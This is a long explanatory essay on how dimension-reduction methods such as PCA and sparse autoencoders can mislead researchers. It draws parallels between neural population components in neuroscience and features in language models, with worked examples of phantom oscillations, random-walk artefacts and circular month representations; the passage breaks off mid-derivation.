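# What disputes over neural population components teach about reading features in AI models

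## What are population components and AI features, and what would make them real?

Population components and AI features are the variables that two fields use to describe large networks of simple units. Systems neuroscience studies how groups of neurons together produce perception, memory and movement. Humphries (2020) notes in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* that recordings now cover thousands of neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice, and tens of thousands across the brain of a baby zebrafish. Nobody can make sense of ten thousand separate traces, so researchers look for a few patterns, called components, that many neurons share, and describe the recording by how strongly each component is present from moment to moment.

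AI researchers have a similar problem. A large language model, a network trained to predict text, computes with long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers stand for and how the model computes with them. They usually describe the model in terms of features. A feature is a property, such as "this passage is in French" or "this request is harmful", that researchers take the model to represent, usually as a direction in the space of those numbers.

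The same dispute recurs in both fields. One team finds a component or feature with an appealing interpretation, and a critic replies that the method, task or choice of data would have produced it anyway. Judging who is right takes some knowledge of what the methods compute.

### Activity space

We can count the spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal) that two neurons, A and B, each fire in five successive time bins.

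| Time bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Neuron B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

On graph paper with neuron A on the horizontal axis and neuron B on the vertical axis, the first time bin is the point (7, 5), the second is (9, 3), and the whole recording is five points joined by a path. A third neuron adds a third axis. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* defines population activity in general as a vector with one entry per neuron for each time bin, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as neurons. Distances, angles and directions work in a thousand dimensions as they do on paper. A direction amounts to a set of weights, one per neuron, and the value of the activity along that direction is the weighted sum of the individual neurons' activity.

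When neurons vary together, their joint activity can be described with fewer numbers than there are neurons. Humphries gives the example of three neurons whose activity always lies on a plane in three-dimensional space, so two numbers are enough to locate any point.

A layer of a language model has the same geometry. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. In Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, the list has 2,304 entries, so each token is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and a long book gives a hundred thousand points or more.

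The axes of the two spaces differ in status. Each axis in the neuroscientist's space belongs to a cell, which has a location, a type and connections. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so one could rotate the coordinates and preserve the computation. The axes are meaningful in another part of the same model, the hidden units of the blocks that transform each token separately, because a nonlinear function acts on each unit by itself.

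Even meaningful axes have turned out to be poor units of explanation. Single units in AI models often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to people. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share units. For the brain, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which researchers could still read task variables from prefrontal cortex activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. Both fields have therefore shifted much of their attention from single units to directions. Researchers still have to choose which directions to use, because even a plane has infinitely many.

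### Principal component analysis, worked by hand

The oldest answer is to pick the directions along which the data vary most. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes the procedure, and the five time bins above are enough data to work through it.

1. Centre the data. Neuron A averages 10 spikes and neuron B averages 6. Subtracting these means leaves the points (−3, −1), (−1, −3), (0, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 1).
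2. Form the covariance matrix. The variance of A is the sum of its squared values divided by the number of bins minus one: (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The variance of B is also 5. The covariance, from the products of A and B, is (3 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The matrix S therefore has 5 and 3 in its top row and 3 and 5 in its bottom row.
3. Take the eigenvectors, which are the directions that S stretches without turning. Multiplying S by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), eight times the original. Multiplying S by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), twice the original. The multipliers 8 and 2 are the eigenvalues.
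4. Compute the variance explained. The eigenvalues are the variances along their directions, and they add up to 10, the same total as the variances of the two neurons. The leading component accounts for 8/10, or 80%, and the other for 20%.

The variance of the data along a unit vector **a** is **a**ᵀS**a**. Maximising this variance while keeping the length of **a** at one gives S**a** = λ**a**, so **a** is an eigenvector of S, and the variance along it is λ.

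The leading component is the sum of the two neurons' activity, up to a scale factor, and the other is their difference. A researcher might call them "overall drive" and "balance". The five bins have the values −2.8, −2.8, 0, 2.8 and 2.8 along the leading component. Bins 1 and 2 have the same value, although A and B fired 7 and 5 spikes in one and 9 and 3 in the other.

Several properties of the output come from the method. The components are at right angles because the procedure requires it. Their signs are arbitrary, so (−1, −1) would have served as well as (1, 1). The components also depend on the scale of measurement, so a neuron whose firing rate varies widely pulls the leading component towards its own axis unless the analyst first divides each neuron's activity by its standard deviation. The number of components to keep is a matter of convention. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% of the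 variance a common cut-off, "if subjective", and say the main uses of PCA are descriptive rather than inferential.

Their own example, which uses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth of *Kuehneotherium*, one of the earliest mammals, shows PCA used well for description. The first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance. The first component's weights all have the same sign, so it tracks the overall size of a tooth. The second contrasts length with height and width, which is an aspect of shape. Plotted on these two axes, the teeth fall into a compact cluster that probably belongs to one species and a broader group from some unidentified relative. PCA produced the eighteen weights, but people who knew about teeth named the components "size" and "shape" and interpreted the clusters as species.

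The same method can be applied to AI models. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, a study of the image classifier AlexNet, reports that principal components of the network's activations strongly affect what the network does and are easier to interpret than individual neurons.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher chooses the property in advance. To look for grammatical tense, one might collect a layer's activations **h** for several thousand sentences, half in the past tense, and fit weights **w** and a constant b so that **w**·**h** + b is positive for the past tense and negative otherwise. Accuracy on sentences not used for fitting measures how well a flat boundary in activity space separates past-tense sentences from the rest. Early studies of language networks used probes to look for syntactic categories,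 semantic roles and sentence length. Neuroscientists used the technique first. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the linear probe is essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which brain-imaging researchers use to infer a stimulus or mental state from the pattern of activity across many small volumes of scanned tissue.

A successful probe shows that the right weights can extract the information, but not that anything inside the system has those weights. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of the decodable representations predicted how people categorised the object.

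A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes an activation **x** of n numbers, turns it into a longer list **z** of m coefficients that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

Here **d**₁ to **d**_m are the learned directions, together called the dictionary, and b is a constant offset. The coefficients come from an encoder, **z** = f(W**x** + **c**), in which W and **c** are learned and f typically sets negative values to zero. Training lowers the average of this quantity:

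‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Counting the active entries would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training could not use it. Barez and colleagues explain that designers usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match. Some newer designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active entries directly.

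The five time bins show how the result differs from PCA. After centring, the autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly with four directions, (3, 1), (−3, −1), (1, 3) and (−1, −3), each scaled to length one. The middle bin needs no direction, and each of the other four is exactly 3.16 times a single direction, so its coefficients sum to 3.16. The two principal directions and their negatives also reconstruct the data perfectly, but each of those four bins needs two of them, and the coefficients, 2.83 and 1.41, sum to 4.24. Training under the sparsity penalty therefore favours the slanted directions. There are four of them in a two-dimensional space, at most one is active at a time, and (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 53 degrees apart instead of 90.

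This toy dictionary has four directions for five points, so it does little more than list the data. Real dictionaries are larger and are trained on more data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 500 million tokens in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, had 73,728 directions, of which between 80 and 320 were active for a typical token. PCA on the same layer could return at most 2,304 components, and nearly every token would have a nonzero value on all of them.

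### Different data, same components

The toy recording's five points now have two exact descriptions, which differ on how the circuit works. In the PCA description, a shared drive and a balance signal both contribute to every active bin. In the sparse description, two sources are active at different times, one driving mainly neuron A and the other mainly neuron B.

PCA is especially permissive in this respect because it uses only the means and the covariance matrix of the data. Reordering the five bins leaves the components the same, although it changes the path through activity space. A figure in Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) shows three datasets that have the same principal components. The first is a single Gaussian cloud, a bell-shaped scatter, and PCA extracts all of its structure. The second consists of several Gaussian clouds, and PCA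 returns axes that match none of the processes that produced them. In the third, the points trace the outline of a dinosaur. They lie on one bent line, so a single coordinate, the distance along the line, would locate every point.

A neuroscientist given only those components could not tell the cloud from the dinosaur. Dyer and Kording conclude that any result of dimension reduction is "compatible with a large family of potential realities". They were commenting on Shinn's demonstration that smoothness in the data alone can produce oscillating components.

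Part of their remedy is to use methods whose assumptions fit the data better, such as methods that don't require components to be at right angles. They also warn that flexible methods can find structure that isn't there. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require right angles, and Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it recovers the true directions. To know the true directions, they generated the data themselves, drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, with the correct dictionary size and sparsity target. They measured fit by variance explained, which for an autoencoder is one minus the ratio of reconstruction error to total variance.

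When some directions occurred much more often than others, as features do in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active entries per activation, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while another type explained about two thirds of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. So recovery is possible under favourable conditions, but the variance explained is a poor indicator of whether it has happened. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, and Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

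### Four things that "real" can mean

Humphries distinguishes two views of components. The weak principle is that dimension reduction is a convenient tool for making sense of complicated recordings. The strong principle is that dimension reduction shows how the circuit operates, because the brain really runs a system with few variables and uses many unreliable neurons to do it. The two principles can lead to different interpretations of a single neuron. If a neuron fires just before a mouse turns left, someone who holds the most extreme form of the strong principle will deny that it is tuned to left turns and say that it contributes heavily to the population trajectory that means "left".

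Perich and Narain take a position near the strong end in *A neural manifold view of the brain*. They hold that a manifold, the surface near which population activity stays, describes "a meaningful biological entity", namely the collective states possible for the population given its wiring and the animal's behaviour. Humphries suspects that both principles hold in the brain. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay for general readers by a neuroscientist who favours the approach, attributes many of the disagreements to a lack of clarity about what the term covers.

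The word "real" needs the same care, because the claims between the weak and strong principles require different evidence. A researcher who calls a component real may mean any of four things.

The most modest claim is that the component summarises the data. Variance explained is evidence for this claim, and it is often true. But a good summary can still leave out something important. Humphries mentions "soloist" neurons, which a low-dimensional summary discards because their activity is independent of the majority. Modelling work he cites suggests that in visual cortex these may be the cells that respond most consistently to a stimulus. The autoencoders similarly missed the rare directions in the artificial data.

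A stronger claim is that the component reflects more than simpler facts about the data imply. In the toy recording, the leading component explains 80% of the variance, but any two neurons with equal variances and a correlation of 0.6 give that figure, so it is not evidence of anything about the circuit beyond the correlation. To support the stronger claim, a researcher has to say which simple facts could have produced the pattern, build a null model or surrogate data that keep only those facts, and run the same analysis on them. For an AI feature, one such comparison is a network with randomised weights.

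The component may also recur in another animal, on another day, in a second training run of the model, or in a second autoencoder trained on the same activations. Hu and colleagues report that individual autoencoder features can be unstable across training runs while the subspaces they occupy recur, so a claim of recurrence needs to specify which of the two it is about. Recurrence is weak evidence if simpler explanations haven't been ruled out, because a biased method will produce the same artefact every time.

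Finally, the claim may be that the system uses the component, meaning that later neurons or layers compute with that quantity and behaviour depends on it. Barez and colleagues include this in their definition of a feature, which must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. They also point out that a successful intervention may not reveal every way a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified.

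These claims cannot be ranked so that each one guarantees those below it. A system can depend on a quantity that accounts for little of the variance, and the largest component in a recording can go unused downstream. Much of the argument about components and features arises because people offer evidence for one claim in support of another. Most often, they treat a high share of variance explained as a sign that the system computes with the component.

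### How far the comparison between brains and models goes

Population components and AI features are closely comparable in how they are inferred. Both fields start from a table of activations, with a column for each unit and a row for each moment or token, and infer a smaller set of variables from it. They also share methods. In 1991 Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. PCA can establish the same things from a covariance matrix, and has the same limits, whether the data come from a monkey or a language model. Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, which grew out of a neuroscientific hypothesis about how brains represent information. When applied to natural images, sparse coding produced basis patterns that resembled the responses of cells in primary visual cortex.

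Researchers have much more access to an AI model than to a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed his field's advantages, the first being that researchers can get the responses of all neurons to arbitrarily many stimuli. A neuroscientist records a limited sample of cells for a limited time, and the cells respond somewhat differently each time the same stimulus is repeated. Someone with a model's weights can read every unit, reset the model to the same state, change one direction and run the same text again. They can also train a fresh copy from another random start, or scramble the weights and repeat the whole analysis.

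Such access removes most of the trouble with small samples and noise, and it makes controls that are slow or impossible in an animal easy to run, but it does not make the answer unique. Korznikov and colleagues had all 100 numbers in each artificial activation, with no measurement noise, and most of their autoencoders still explained the variance with the wrong directions.

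## Can the method produce a pattern that the data do not contain?

PCA can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates. Maxwell Shinn named these waves phantom oscillations in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) and traced them to two properties of recordings. One is smoothness, where activity at one moment or place resembles activity at the next. The other is a shift in time or space, for example when the same response arrives slightly earlier in one neuron than in another. Almost all neuroscience data have at least one of these properties.

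The arithmetic is correct. The waves are the directions of greatest variance, and adding them in the right proportions gives back the data. An engineer can build a single square pulse out of sine waves in the same way, even though the pulse does not oscillate. A researcher makes a mistake by treating one wave from the sum as a process in its own right, such as a rhythm or a return to an earlier state.

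### Smooth data

The waves are easiest to understand if we look at how PCA treats time. Put the centred recording in a table **X**, with a row for each time bin and a column for each neuron. Up to a constant factor, the covariance matrix is **X**ᵀ**X**, so the weights **v** of a component satisfy **X**ᵀ**Xv** = λ**v**. Multiplying both sides by **X** gives

**XX**ᵀ(**Xv**) = λ(**Xv**)

The component's time course is **Xv**, the list of its values in each time bin. Time courses are therefore eigenvectors of a second matrix, **G** = **XX**ᵀ, whose entry for bins s and t measures how similar the population activity was in those two bins.

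Now suppose that the similarity has translation symmetry: it depends only on how far apart the two moments are, so that G(s, t) = g(s − t). Suppose also, to avoid trouble at the ends, that the bins form a ring. Applying **G** to the wave cos(ωt) gives

Σ g(r) cos(ω(t − r)) = cos(ωt) Σ g(r) cos(ωr) + sin(ωt) Σ g(r) sin(ωr)

where the sums run over all separations r. Similarity is the same forwards and backwards, so the terms of the last sum cancel in pairs. What remains is the original wave multiplied by the number λ(ω) = Σ g(r) cos(ωr). Every wave that fits a whole number of times around the ring is thus an eigenvector, whatever the individual neurons were doing. The neurons affect only the eigenvalues. If similarity falls off gradually with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and PCA lists them first.

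You can check this by hand with six places around a circular track. The only input is how similarity falls with distance: it is 6 between a place and itself, 4 between neighbours, 1 between places two steps apart and 0 between opposite places. The slowest wave is (1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½). Multiplying it by the first row of **G** gives 6 + 2 − ½ + 0 − ½ + 2 = 9, which is nine times its first entry. The other rows give the same ratio, so its eigenvalue is 9. The wave that goes round twice has an eigenvalue of 1, and the pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 has an eigenvalue of 0. Centring removes the constant pattern, and each of the two slower waves has a sine and a cosine version, so the variances are 9, 9, 1, 1 and 0. The first two components explain 90% of the variance, and plotting one against the other puts the places on a circle.

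The blogger Konstantin (2012) demonstrated the effect with data that look nothing like a wave. He drew 50 random levels and held each for five entries, making an irregular staircase of 250 entries. He then made a thousand copies, shifted each by a random amount, and ran PCA on them. The components were sine and cosine waves because random shifting makes all positions statistically alike, so the covariance between two positions can depend only on the distance between them.

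The same eigenvectors appear in other fields. In physics, *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derived them for systems that look the same from every site of a regular grid. The eigenvalues come from the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations. Dyer and Kording point to work from the early 1990s in which PCA of photographs produced Fourier components, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness.

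Population geneticists had a dispute over such patterns fifteen years before Shinn's paper. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, and interpreted the gradients and waves on the maps as traces of particular migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that similar gradients and waves generally arise when PCA is applied to spatial data. They can arise just because people who live near each other tend to be genetically similar. The migrations may still have happened, but the maps were much weaker evidence for them than they had seemed.

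### Small differences in timing

Time shifts between neurons can produce an extra component even when the whole population carries a single signal. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) reports an example from 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. The analysis, a variant of PCA that separates the effects of different task variables, found several components related to the monkey's decision. The second and third closely resembled the first and second time derivatives of the leading one.

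An appendix to the paper explains why. Suppose every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal z(t), and neuron i scales it by a_i. The population then moves back and forth along one line, and PCA finds one component. But the experimenters had recorded the neurons in different sessions, and the onset of a self-timed response varies from one session to another. Give neuron i a small time shift τ_i, and a Taylor expansion yields

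y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

Let **a** be the list of scales and **b** the list of products a_i τ_i. The population activity is now approximately **a** z(t) + **b** z′(t). If **a** and **b** are at right angles, the covariance matrix becomes

**C** ≈ **aa**ᵀ⟨z²⟩ + **bb**ᵀ⟨z′²⟩

with the angle brackets standing for averages over time. The cross terms drop out because z begins and ends at the same level, which makes the average of z times z′ zero. PCA finds a second component along **b**, and its time course is the derivative of the signal. Keeping further terms of the expansion adds components shaped like higher derivatives.

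These extra components need not be small. For a bell-shaped signal with standard deviation σ and shifts with standard deviation s, the formula gives the second component s²/(2σ²) times the variance of the leading one. If s is 100 milliseconds and σ is 200 milliseconds, the second component has one eighth of the leading component's variance.

The derivative of a single bump is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. Plotting the derivative against the bump gives a loop that leaves the origin on one side and returns on the other. A population whose activity rises and falls only once, with imperfect alignment, therefore appears to rotate. Loops of this kind are also part of the dispute about rotations in motor cortex.

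Time shifts between neurons' responses produce a derivative component whatever causes them. The shifts can come from pooling sessions, as Kobak and colleagues suspected in their data, or from some neurons responding later than others on every trial. In the second case, the derivative component reflects a real difference in latency, but it is still not a second signal. Recording the neurons simultaneously would distinguish the two cases.

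*How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) gives an example from real data. It compares two ways of preparing the recordings for PCA over a three-second window, one of which averages the activity first. The first two components from the averaged data looked sensible, with a ramp in areas that prepare movement and a decline near visual areas. The next two looked like sinusoids, which the study attributes to small offsets between the underlying signals. It uses the other method for the rest of the analysis.

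### Random walks

A random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step, has about as little structure as a path can have. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out the result of applying PCA to a random walk with many more dimensions than steps.

In so many dimensions, random steps are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. Measured from the starting point, the similarity of positions s and t is then simply the number of steps they have in common, which is the smaller of s and t. The matrix of these similarities has a very plain inverse, with 2 along the diagonal, −1 on either side of it and an exception in one corner. Applying the inverse to a time course u therefore gives 2u_t − u_(t−1) − u_(t+1), and for a cosine this works out as

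2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t − 1)) − cos(θ(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos θ) cos(θt)

So the eigenvectors are again cosines. For a long walk of n steps, the cosines that fit have θ = πk/n, where k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The original matrix has eigenvalues 1/[2(1 − cos θ)], which are close to n²/(π²k²) for small θ. Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, the k-th component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the total variance.

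| Component | Share of variance | Time course over the whole walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Half a cycle: a steady passage from one extreme to the other |
| 2 | 15% | One cycle: out and back, turning at the midpoint |
| 3 | 7% | One and a half cycles |
| 4 | 4% | Two cycles |

Two components explain 76% of the variance of a path that uses a new dimension at every step, and twelve explain about 95%. Percentages this high therefore don't show that a process is low-dimensional.

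Plotting any two components of the walk against each other gives an equally suggestive pattern, a Lissajous curve, which is a curve whose coordinates are all sine waves. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola, with its turning point halfway through the walk. The third plotted against the second crosses itself and encloses a loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the resulting curves were nearly indistinguishable from the predicted ones. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the steps, as long as they average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. If the walk has a constant drift, the leading component follows the drift and the remaining ones behave as before.

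### Turning points in training

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied random walks because training changes a network's weights in small steps, and researchers had been using PCA to plot the path of the weights since at least 2016. Some had remarked that two components captured most of the variance.

The comparison used ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, over 150,000 steps of training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions to make the computation feasible, then applied PCA to 1,500-step stretches from the beginning, middle and end, and to the whole run. The variances of the components matched those of a random walk with drift, and the plots from the middle of training were almost identical to Lissajous curves, except that the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. The training path of a much simpler linear classifier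 resembled a random walk early on, but by the middle of training its variances had flattened, as they do in a random walk that is constantly pulled back toward one point.

ResNet-50-v2 did learn, ending with 71% accuracy on images held out from training. But the plot shows little of this learning, since an undirected path gives nearly the same curve. Someone who saw only the parabola might report that training had two phases, with a change of direction between them.

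A commenter on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* gave a good reply to this. The commenter, who had worked on such plots, agreed that people had made fools of themselves over Lissajous curves, but warned against the opposite error. According to the commenter, if a process really develops in stages, the leading component tends to track how far development has progressed, and the turning point of the second tends to mark the middle of development, even when this is far from the middle of the elapsed time. The commenter had noticed this in several systems but had only part of a proof, and advised readers to treat the claim with caution.

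The second principal component will inevitably have a turning point, but a small example suggests that its timing depends on what happened during training. Suppose a training run spends its first tenth in state A, its second tenth in state B and the rest in state C, and that the moves from A to B and from B to C are equally long and at right angles. PCA then orders the states A, B, C along the leading component, and the second component turns at B, between 10% and 20% of the way through the run. In a steady random walk, it would turn at 50%.

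An early turning point still doesn't prove that there were stages. Training usually takes larger steps at the start, and this alone can distort the curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on artificial data, measured how fast its steps shrank, and ran a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. Plots of the training run and the random walk looked very similar. To interpret a turning point, one therefore needs another measurement that changes at the same time.

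Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had such a measurement in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to work out a numerical rule from a few examples and apply it to the next case. A model can do this with ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. It can also memorise the training rules and guess which one applies. Models trained on an intermediate number of rules first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it towards memorisation.

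Carroll and colleagues recorded each model's predictions on 512 fixed sequences at many points in training and applied PCA to all the models together. Two components captured 27.5% of the variance. The paths of the intermediate models bent towards the point that represents ridge regression before heading for the point that represents memorisation. A Lissajous curve would also bend, as Carroll and colleagues warn in an appendix. They say they trust the trend because it agrees with a separate measure.

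That measure was the models' error on sequences with new rules. For intermediate models it fell and then rose, as it should if they learned a general method and later gave it up. Carroll and colleagues also directly measured how far each model's predictions were from those of the two methods, without projecting them onto two components. All the models had paths that changed gradually, but the pull towards ridge regression varied with the number of rules in training. If the pull were purely an artefact of smoothness, I would expect it to vary less between models.

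### Activations along layers and texts

A network provides other ordered series besides its weights. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's path through the layers is a sum of a few dozen steps in a space of thousands of dimensions. *The purposeful drunkard* concludes that if activations plotted from layer to layer behave like a random walk, the plot has revealed no pattern in how the layers process the data.

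The argument from smoothness can also apply to activations along a text or a chain of reasoning, even though they are not a running sum. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and researchers often average over sentences or reasoning steps, which smooths the series further. If similarity then depends mainly on distance in the text, the leading component will drift from beginning to end, and the second will move away and then return. On a plot, the model will seem to change course halfway through its reasoning. If some units also register a property a few tokens later than others, the delay adds the derivative-shaped component and its loop. The circles of months in language models raise the related question of whether they appear because similarity depends mainly on distance in the calendar.

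In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) checked their own result for phantom oscillations. They had trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned a list of values for each number, and three principal components of these lists arranged the numbers along a helix. Nuclei with similar numbers of protons and neutrons have similar properties, so one could expect this smoothness to produce waves.

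To defend their result, they deleted all but the leading components from the network's activations and found that a relatively small number preserved most of its accuracy. This shows that the network can work with those directions, but it does little to rule out phantom oscillations, which also lie along directions of high variance. Keeping those directions would preserve most of the variation in the data even if the oscillations were an artefact of the method.

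Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The proton components also separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness cannot explain this, because an even-odd split changes sign at every step, which is the highest possible frequency. The split matches a known effect in nuclear physics, the pairing of particles, so it is better evidence of learned structure than the helix is. Kitouni and colleagues tested the helix further by stretching a fitted one. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, much as the main term of the standard formula for binding energy would.

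A wave in the components is hard to interpret when the underlying system does cycle, because the wave could come from the system or from the method. *On the Generalisation of Koopman Representations for Chaotic System Control* (2025) compares learned representations of the Lorenz system with those from PCA. The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, and its path keeps circling within a bounded region. The paper warns that phantom oscillations may explain the performance of one PCA version, which includes time derivatives.

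### Which checks catch the artefact

Cross-validation, the usual safeguard against mistaking noise for signal, is of little help. It tests whether components found in one part of the data also describe another part, and Shinn showed that phantom oscillations pass this test. If we split the 10,000 dimensions of a random walk into two halves that move independently, PCA will find the same half-cycle and full cycle in each, because both halves change gradually even though they share no signal.

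Shuffling the time bins is misleading for a similar reason. It destroys the smoothness along with any real dynamics, so every slowly changing series stands out from its shuffled version. A fair comparison needs artificial data that are as smooth as the real data but have no oscillation. For a training run, this could be a random walk with the same step sizes.

Comparing paths from different experimental conditions is more informative than looking at one path, but it can also mislead. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on recordings made from outside the skull, plots the paths of brain activity while people move a hand or imagine moving it. It cautions that a visible separation between the paths is not sufficient evidence of a neural effect, since eye movements or muscle activity can produce one, and recommends checking which sensors contribute to the component. Because the paths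 are smooth, two that drift apart by chance will stay apart for many time bins in a row, which makes the separation look more reliable than it is.

*Monte Carlo SSA Detecting irregular oscillations in the presence of coloured noise* applies a smooth null model to climate data. It examines a relative of PCA that works on overlapping stretches of a single time series, and compares the results with coloured noise, which has stronger slow fluctuations than fast ones but no cycle. In two historical temperature records, the evidence for climate oscillations lasting years or decades was considerably weaker than earlier analyses had suggested. The paper still identifies several oscillations, with periods both longer and shorter than a year.

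## If the statistics of text predict a circle of months, does the model have a circle feature?

Several language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, in calendar order. PCA also produces circles from data in which similarity depends only on distance. This explanation applies to the months too, but the pattern of similarity is in the text the models learned from, which changes what the circle is evidence for.

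### Circles, curves and maps inside language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Mistral 7B, an open model. They grouped dictionary directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the result. They defined a feature as truly two-dimensional if no choice of axes splits it into two independent features or two that never occur together. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by this definition, and the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In all three, the items lay in order around a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first reflected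 how strongly the group was active.

Simple probes can recover places and dates from a model's activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear regressions from the activations to latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of the fit. They accounted for 89% of the variation in the release dates of songs, films and books, but only 36% for locations within New York City.

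Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that such a probe could produce a map even if the model recorded only which country a place is in. The regression could give each country's direction a weight equal to the country's latitude, so the map would come from the probe. They therefore trained the probe with one country left out at a time. It usually placed the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own.

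A successful linear probe also doesn't show that the model represents the quantity along a straight line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters since the last break. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) likewise recovers a curve for release dates from a Llama-2 model, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

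### From word counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced these shapes to the frequency with which words appear near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur in the same short stretch of text. Their normalised co-occurrence matrix has the entries

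M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

An entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they occur together twice as often, and −0.67 if half as often. Moderate values are close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), a standard measure of association between words.

Word embedding models, such as word2vec, are simple models that give each word one fixed vector and train only on which words occur together. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that the vectors they learn are built from the leading eigenvectors of **M**, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors is therefore approximately the matrix entry for those words.

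The assumption is translation symmetry. For words that sit at positions x_i on some continuum, such as the calendar,

P_ij = P_i P_j C(|x_i − x_j|)

for some function C. January and February should then go together about as strongly as November and December do. On a cycle, the eigenvectors are the sine and cosine waves derived earlier for places around a ring. For the twelve months, numbered m = 0 to 11, the n-th pair of components is

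√(λ_n/6) cos(2πnm/12) and √(λ_n/6) sin(2πnm/12)

where λ_n is the eigenvalue of the wave that goes round n times a year.

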